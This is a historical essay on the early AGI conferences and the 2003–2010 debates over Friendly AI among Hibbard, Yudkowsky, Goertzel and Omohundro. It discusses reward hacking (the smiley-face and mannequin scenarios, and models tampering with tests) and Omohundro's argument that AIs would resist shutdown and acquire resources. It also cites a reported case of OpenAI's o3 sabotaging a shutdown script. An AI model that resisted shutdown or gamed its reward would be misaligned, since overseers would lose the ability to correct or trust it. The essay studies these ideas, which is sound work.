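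The organisers particularly wanted papers on projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, a concrete engineering plan and some results. They would also take pure theory and early-stage work, and they welcomed any technique, including ones they had "never heard of". By September, when Klein (2007) sent out a revised call, *CFP*, they had moved the deadline from 30 September to 15 October and secured the cooperation of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society.

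AGI-08 ran from 1 to 3 March 2008 at the university's FedEx Institute of Technology. A press text, *Taking A.I. To The Next Level* (2008), put attendance at 100 researchers, most of them PhD-level scientists from universities and company laboratories. That was about two and a half times the number in Bethesda.

Each technical session at AGI-08 had a theme, such as reasoning, learning or brain modelling. Several speakers gave talks and then took questions together as a panel, so researchers with unrelated methods answered side by side. The programme also included a poster session, a panel called "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance" and a closing panel on the future of the research. A workshop on ethics and the future followed the main conference.

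The organisers' contents list for the AGI-08 proceedings has 32 full papers, 9 short position statements and 9 workshop papers. These add up to 50, although the total in the heading above the list is 49.

### What the papers proposed

In *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, editors Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) said they had welcomed ideas at every stage of maturity. The most mature system was Soar, which John Laird had created with Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. Soar keeps a description of its current situation in a working memory and stores what it knows as if-then rules. It uses the rules that match the situation to generate possible next steps, then picks one. If it gets stuck, for example because two steps are rated equally good, it treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and saves the answer as a rule so that it will not get stuck there again.

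For most of its history, Soar had used only symbols and a handful of mechanisms. Laird described major additions, including non-symbolic representations, new ways of learning and new long-term memories. With these additions, Soar was becoming more like Novamente, with many specialised parts, though it had started by trying to do as much as possible with very few. Laird did not claim that the extended architecture had reached general intelligence.

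Sergey Pankov proposed a practical approximation to AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, that samples programs at random according to their weights. The simplest version generates each program by tossing a coin for every bit. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is the weight AIXI gives it. The agent can draw many programs, discard those that contradict its experience, and base its predictions on the rest.

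Coin-tossing is unlikely to produce most useful programs because they are long. A particular 30-bit program turns up about once in a billion draws, and 30 bits are too few to hold four ordinary characters of text. A practical method has to search more efficiently while keeping the link to the weights. Pankov intended his algorithm for real-world problems that require both short-term and long-term planning with limited computing power, but his abstract mentions no problem it had solved.

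Brian Milch came closest to anticipating later developments. He argued that a human-level system would need a huge amount of knowledge about the world, and that the most feasible way to supply it was to let the system learn from text, images and video online. He proposed using a Bayesian probability model, which would explain the data by forming hypotheses about particular objects and events and about general patterns. The language models of the 2020s learned from much the same sources, but they were neural networks trained to predict text, and nobody had to specify such hypotheses for them.

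Selmer Bringsjord and six colleagues presented Eddie, a four-year-old boy in Second Life who could reason about beliefs and reach the same conclusions as human children of his age. Psychologists often test this ability by moving a toy while someone is out of the room and asking a child where that person will look for it. Eddie's answers came from the researchers' formal theory of mind, so the demonstration was a success for the theory but gave little evidence about whether a machine could acquire such an understanding by itself.

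Wang's "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?" had no software to demonstrate. He distinguished five things that researchers might want to copy from human intelligence, and still uses the scheme in his online guide:

| What to copy | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The machine works like a brain | Detailed brain models |
| Behaviour | It acts like a person | The Turing test |
| Capability | It solves problems that only people could solve | AlphaGo |
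| Function | It can learn, reason, perceive and so on | Soar |
| Principle | It follows the general rule that makes minds rational | AIXI, NARS |

Wang considers all five goals legitimate, but he argues that the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach the others. The Memphis programme supports his argument. De Garis was planning an artificial brain of about 15,000 neural-network modules to control a robot, and Pankov would have learned almost nothing from its success. With five goals, the conference had no common test of whether the field had advanced.

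### How new was the community?

Of the 32 full papers at AGI-08, 24 had no author who had contributed to the 2006 proceedings. Novamente was less prominent. Four of the twelve chapters in which the Bethesda speakers presented their own research were about Novamente, whereas Goertzel was an author of only three of the full papers in Memphis.

Many of the newcomers had already been working on general intelligence under other names. Laird had been working on general agents for about 25 years. Goertzel's team had presented Novamente at a 2004 AAAI symposium called "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research". A special issue of *AI Magazine* with the same title (Vol. 27, No. 2, 2006) appeared less than a month after the Bethesda workshop. Cassimatis was one of its editors, and Pat Langley wrote in it about cognitive architectures such as Soar, which are general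 blueprints for a mind. A few months after the Memphis conference, Goertzel described Soar and Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts begun in 1984, as classic AGI projects in *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2008).

In their introduction to the 2006 proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered several objections, among them the claims that ordinary AI already included AGI and that AGI was impossible, premature or "nothing but hype". The first had some force, because mainstream researchers such as Laird and Langley were already pursuing something similar. But there were few of them. Goertzel estimated that about 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference wanted to talk about human-level intelligence. He considered this progress, since there had been no sessions on it five years earlier.

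The subject was respectable enough for senior researchers to discuss. At AAAI's symposium for its elected fellows in July 2006, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke on whether anyone could design an architecture for human-level intelligence (AAAI 2006). Kurzweil, an invited speaker, expressed confidence in the title of his talk that an AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years (transcribed in Chao and Aggarwal 2006, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*).

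The AGI meetings were distinctive for their openness to futurists and amateurs and their explicit interest in machines beyond the human level. Their participants also took a more combative view of the rest of the field. Wang wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for another AAAI symposium in 2006, that AI "is not what it should be". Joscha Bach began his Memphis paper by saying that most people regarded the original project of AI as a failure.

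Established researchers gave the new label cautious support. The first call for papers named a programme committee of 40, including Cyc founder Douglas Lenat, British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, and Christian Lebiere, a developer of the cognitive architecture ACT-R. None of these three is among the 28 people the editors thanked for reviewing papers. Wang says that mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept the AGI view of intelligence at the time, and that its supporters set up their own conferences and journal for this reason.

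### The series since 2008

The second conference met in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009. According to Goertzel in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, it drew 67 submissions, substantially more than the first year. The organisers accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* began publication that December, with Wang as editor.

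More than 200 people came to the fourth conference, at Google's headquarters in 2011. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes a report by Goertzel, who wrote that the conference had less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than the earlier ones. The series also attracted prominent outsiders, including Richard Sutton, who gave a keynote in 2010, and Yoshua Bengio, who gave one in 2014. Both later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

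The 2018 conference was part of a larger event in Prague. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) reported that 37% of attendees polled expected human-level AI within ten years, or by 2028.

The conference series has continued every year, including at Reykjavík University in 2025 and San Francisco State University in 2026. It is run by the AGI Society, which the organisers registered as a nonprofit in 2011, with Goertzel now its chair and Wang its vice-chair. When Wang updated his guide in February 2026, he listed ChatGPT among the representative AGI projects, alongside AIXI, ACT-R and Cyc, and objected that many people now equate AGI with large language models.

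## How AGI researchers answered the case for Friendly AI, 2003 to 2008

In 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI would keep its goals. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised the problems of who would choose the goals and how to get them into a machine. He and Yudkowsky argued about both on and off until 2006 on the AGI and SL4 mailing lists.

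### Who chooses the values?

Hibbard had published his plan in a 2001 journal article, "Super-Intelligent Machines". The plan relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy.

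Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, thought the bigger problem was political. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, which would give the AIs their owners' values of profit or political and military power. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI much as they regulate cars and household chemicals, with an agency to monitor development. He also complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself.

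Yudkowsky replied within a day. He admitted that the definitions were missing and agreed that this was alarming, but he rejected Hibbard's political argument. He thought Hibbard wrongly assumed that AIs are tools that improve gradually and at about the same rate for everyone, that giving an AI a chosen morality is easy, and that an official could tell from a design whether it was safe. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, and he thought a company that tried to build a greedy AI would fail to make it greedy and might destroy the world by accident. He said people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He conceded that AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement might be a matter for ordinary politics.

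Hibbard was right about who would own AI. A few very rich companies now run the leading systems on computers that cost billions, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them. These systems have also improved over years, without a hard takeoff so far, which strengthens the case for his political approach. But Yudkowsky was right that inspection would be hard, since nobody can reliably determine a neural network's values from its design. He had also feared that people with little understanding of intelligence might build AI by brute force, given "truly insane amounts of computing power", which is a harsh but fair description of what happened.

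### Mannequins and smiley faces

On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky criticized the training method itself. He wrote that an AI rewarded for signs of human happiness could satisfy its goal with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The method would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people, so tests on a weak AI would not reveal the problem.

Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-response machine would behave like this. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later attaches these simple values to a rich understanding of her. An intelligent AI, he argued, would similarly learn that human happiness involves family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Hibbard said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

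The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether an AI built on that plan would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

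This misses the objection. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but doubted that it would put them in different categories when deciding what to pursue. In an example he gave that June, an AI learns from fifteen cases. Three are smiles, marked as good, and twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. The rules "smiling people are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen cases, and the training can't decide between them because it contained no smiley faces.

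An AI that learned the second rule would know that a smiley face is not a person, but it would have no reason to care, and greater intelligence would only make it better at producing smiley faces. Hibbard seemed to expect the AI to notice that this was not what its programmers meant. But nobody gives an AI its code to check against their intentions. "The AI *is* the code," as Yudkowsky put it. Hibbard's marriage doesn't help his case either, because he has human emotions that make a doll a poor substitute for a wife, while an AI would have only what its builders managed to put in.

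Hibbard had given a better answer in a 2004 paper. The AI would never stop learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from people would reinforce what it learned. If it began to count smiley faces as people, they would correct it. Yudkowsky replied that the same problem would arise with agreement, since the AI could fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard insisted that a sufficiently intelligent AI would classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". But here he assumed what he needed to show: that training can make an AI value real agreement and not just the signal that normally indicates it.

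Yudkowsky had no working alternative. When Hibbard pressed him, he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct. Later systems support part of what each man said. Language models can explain why people would not want smiling dolls in place of their families, so machines can learn the human consensus that Hibbard had in mind. But systems trained on reward still get it in ways their trainers did not intend, such as tampering with a test instead of fixing the program it checks.

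### The panel on responsible AGI

Hibbard also thought that the futurists were excluding his political views from their events. On 10 May 2006 he objected that the Singularity Summit at Stanford had no speaker in favour of regulating AI, and suggested inviting the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader interested in new technology (Hibbard, 2006). Jeff Medina replied that Hibbard could submit questions.

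Less than two weeks later, Medina was on the responsible-AGI panel at the Bethesda workshop. The other speakers were Yudkowsky, de Garis, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, and Ari Heljakka and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, who both worked on Novamente. *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?* (Yudkowsky, Medina and colleagues, 2006) contains the discussion, including audience contributions, lightly edited by the speakers. It is a seven-page chapter at the back of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, and the only one in the book mainly about safety.

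The panelists' published views differed widely. De Garis thought a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about human welfare, and compared this with how humans exploit less intelligent animals. Yudkowsky thought a mind could care about people if its designers first solved a very hard theoretical problem. Bugaj put more weight on upbringing. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, he and Goertzel proposed that people should treat early AGI systems ethically, both for the systems' sake and to teach them good principles. They wanted those principles to be logically coherent and to match what the system experienced and observed.

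### Could anyone prove an AI Friendly?

Yudkowsky hoped for something close to a mathematical proof that an AI would stay Friendly. Legg, then Hutter's doctoral student, argued on his blog in 2006 that nobody could give one.

This kind of doubt is based on a theorem that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do a specified thing, such as print the word "yes". The same limit seems to apply to determining whether an AI will ever harm a human.

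But the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and designers can choose which program to write. Engineers can prove that a particular circuit multiplies correctly, even though no procedure could check every possible program for multiplication. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a provably Friendly AI. Unlike multiplication, however, Friendliness has no agreed definition. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cited Legg on the difficulty of stating Friendliness formally, and added that a proof might also need a formal description of the physical world, for which physics has no complete theory.

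Hibbard doubted that a proof of perpetual friendliness was possible, and said that "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. The blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* expresses the same doubt, and predicts that someone experimenting with advanced machine learning will produce a superintelligence unexpectedly. If so, a proof could come too late even if one is possible. Builders without a proof would still face the risk of an unfriendly AI, and would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

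### The ethics workshop in Memphis

The organisers of the AGI-08 ethics workshop thought that earlier discussions of AGI's effects had often ignored the technical details. They wanted to discuss ethics in light of the research presented at the conference. Ronald Arkin's paper in the main programme already did this for a more immediate problem by describing how to build ethical limits into robots that can kill.

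De Garis, in "The Artilect War", was the gloomiest of the workshop's speakers. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine with godlike intelligence. He expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who would want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would go to war to stop them. He thought such a war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, could kill billions. Like Gubrud in 1997, he described a catastrophe that people could cause before any machine turned against them.

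J. Storrs Hall was more hopeful in "Engineering Utopia", where he argued that machines could develop a conscience, perhaps a better one than ours. One argument for such optimism is that moral behaviour evolved because cooperation is beneficial, so intelligent machines should recognise its value too. Mark Waser took the idea further in 2008, arguing that Friendly AI was essentially inevitable. But cooperation is most beneficial between parties who need each other, and a machine that can do everything better than people has much less to gain from cooperating with them.

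Goertzel and Bugaj offered a theory of moral education. At the 2006 workshop, Goertzel's team had adapted the child psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development to AI, with infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive stages. The new paper added a matching moral progression, from a pre-ethical stage through conventional and mature ethics to an "enlightened" one. Teachers would suit their lessons to the AI's current stage. This gave developers something to do with an early system, which few other proposals did. But a child already has human emotions that a teacher can work with. An AI could pass through the early stages by learning what its teachers reward, and they would see the same good behaviour as if it had adopted their values.

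Hibbard still worried about money and power. In *Open Source AI* he predicted that intelligent machines would make their owners very rich while leaving most people unable to support themselves. He also predicted that people would be able to buy brain extensions. Those who could not afford good ones might no longer understand the languages of those who could, which would leave them with no meaningful part in politics.

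### "The Basic AI Drives"

The workshop paper with the most lasting influence was *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had posted it the previous November and spoke about it in Memphis on 3 March. He later published a transcript of the talk as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

His example was a robot built to play chess. Suppose it expects to win another 1,000 games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and that resisting would take the time it needs to win ten games. If its only goal is to win, it does better by resisting, because it then wins 990 games instead of none. It would therefore resist even if it had no fear of death.

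The same reasoning gives the robot other aims. It has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to lose, because an AI judges a new goal by its current one, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2002. More computing power would help it win, and so would money to buy computing power or copies of itself on other people's machines. The argument applies to almost any goal besides chess, including making people happy. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

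Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would make its preferences consistent. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, but poorer. To avoid such waste, it would rank outcomes on a single scale, called a utility function. It would then protect both this function and its means of measuring success. For example, a chess robot that cares about winning would not want a faulty scoreboard that reports wins it never had. This argument gives Hibbard's plan some support, but only if training has made the AI care about happy people and not about the reward signal itself.

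The argument applies only to systems that understand their own situation and plan ahead. It doesn't apply to Deep Blue, which was built to win at chess but had no information about the possibility of being unplugged. Other reasons can also outweigh a system's reason to resist shutdown, and designers might give an AI a goal that includes accepting it. It remains an open question whether they can do this reliably in a system that is good at finding ways around obstacles.

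Later researchers have tested both Omohundro's reasoning and the behaviour he predicted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which an agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region of the universe may still strip it of resources to use elsewhere. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in the theory from four directions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This fits Omohundro's prediction but is weaker evidence for his explanation, since training may simply have rewarded the model for getting around obstacles to finishing a task.

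### Goertzel at the Singularity Institute

By the time of the Memphis workshop, Goertzel was working for the Singularity Institute, whose central idea he had disputed in 2002. He was already its director of research when Norm Nason published the interview *Ben Goertzel* on 20 October 2007. Goertzel told Nason that the Novamente team cared about ethics but was "first and foremost concerned with making the AGI", while the institute concentrated on making sure that AGI would be beneficial. Novamente and the institute were then still considering OpenCog, which began about three months later with some funding from the institute.

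In the same interview, Goertzel said that a singularity by 2020 was achievable with a concerted effort, and that he would be watching for "ethical gotchas along the way". Novamente would empathise with people by building a small simulation of everyone it met, which he thought was roughly how human empathy works. It was also wired to want to put itself in their place. He expected a machine to become better at this than people because it would make fewer stupid or emotionally biased mistakes. But a con artist also puts himself in his victim's place, so even if Novamente could work out what people felt, it would still need a separate reason to be kind to them.

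Less than a year later, Yudkowsky (2008) described the AGI community much more harshly. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalled meeting the head of a funded corporate AGI project at an early conference. In his view, the man, like nearly everyone in the field, was rushing to write code without a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving AI stable. Over lunch, he learned that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that no one had to pass any test to start an AGI project.

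He found the people at AGI conferences strikingly "ordinary", better than the average AI researcher but well below the leading researchers in mainstream AI. He thought the best researchers knew how hard the problem was and worked on something else. He made an exception for Omohundro. He considered the rest neither evil nor individually dangerous, but thought "the mob of them" was dangerous because they could learn from one another's partial successes. OpenCog, which his own institute had helped to fund, was meant to make such sharing easier.

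One creationist is weak evidence about a field, and nobody else can check Yudkowsky's impressions of how clever people were. He made a more useful argument when he warned that a breakthrough could bring in much stronger researchers, whose understanding of Friendly AI might be quite different. Many stronger researchers did arrive once deep learning began to work.

Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he addressed the common argument that a careful project would lose to a careless one. He thought researchers who said this could easily imagine a rival beating them, but not their own mistake killing everyone. He had once planned to rush ahead himself. In late 2002 he looked back at his proposals from 1997, realised what they would have done, and decided he was not ready to write code.

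Legg objected in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who solved Friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in winning unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both may have been right, since Legg was predicting who would build AGI first and the reply was about whether being first would be worthwhile.

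At least one member of Goertzel's circle, Moshe Looks, took Yudkowsky's side. Looks's doctoral work became Novamente's method for evolving programs, and by 2011 he had moved to Google. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Looks telling AI developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was still working on goal drift in 2010. That March, in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010), he outlined a design called GOLEM for an AGI that would keep its original goals even after improving itself beyond its creators' understanding. He acknowledged that this was closely related to Yudkowsky's problem of provably Friendly AI, though he preferred not to put it that way.

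In October Goertzel published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of Friendliness would probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel accepted that AGI might threaten human existence. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument that disaster was likely, so he put one together himself. In his version, most possible minds would not care about people, human values are complex and easy to get slightly but fatally wrong, and a hard takeoff would leave no time to correct a mistake.

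Goertzel replied that people would design and teach an AGI rather than pick a mind at random, which ought to make it much more likely to share their values. He also doubted that a hard takeoff would come before people had a chance to study less advanced systems. His first reply defeats an argument that rests on counting possible minds, but not the mannequin objection, in which people choose the AI's goal and train it, and it still learns the wrong rule.

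In 2012 Goertzel and Joel Pitt wrote that a guarantee of Friendliness was probably unattainable, and that developers should try to improve the odds instead. They recommended teaching AGI systems ethics in stages, keeping the early steps of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved, and developing AGI in the open. They thought a ban would fail because countries that ignored it would gain an advantage and cheating would be hard to detect. They also wanted advanced AGI developed early, before better infrastructure let people with little interest in ethics rush ahead by brute force.

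Goertzel's position in 2025 was much the same. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that autumn, he answered with an essay called "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". He argued again that an AGI's values would depend on how people built and raised it, and that the safest course was to develop it openly, with no single company or government in control.
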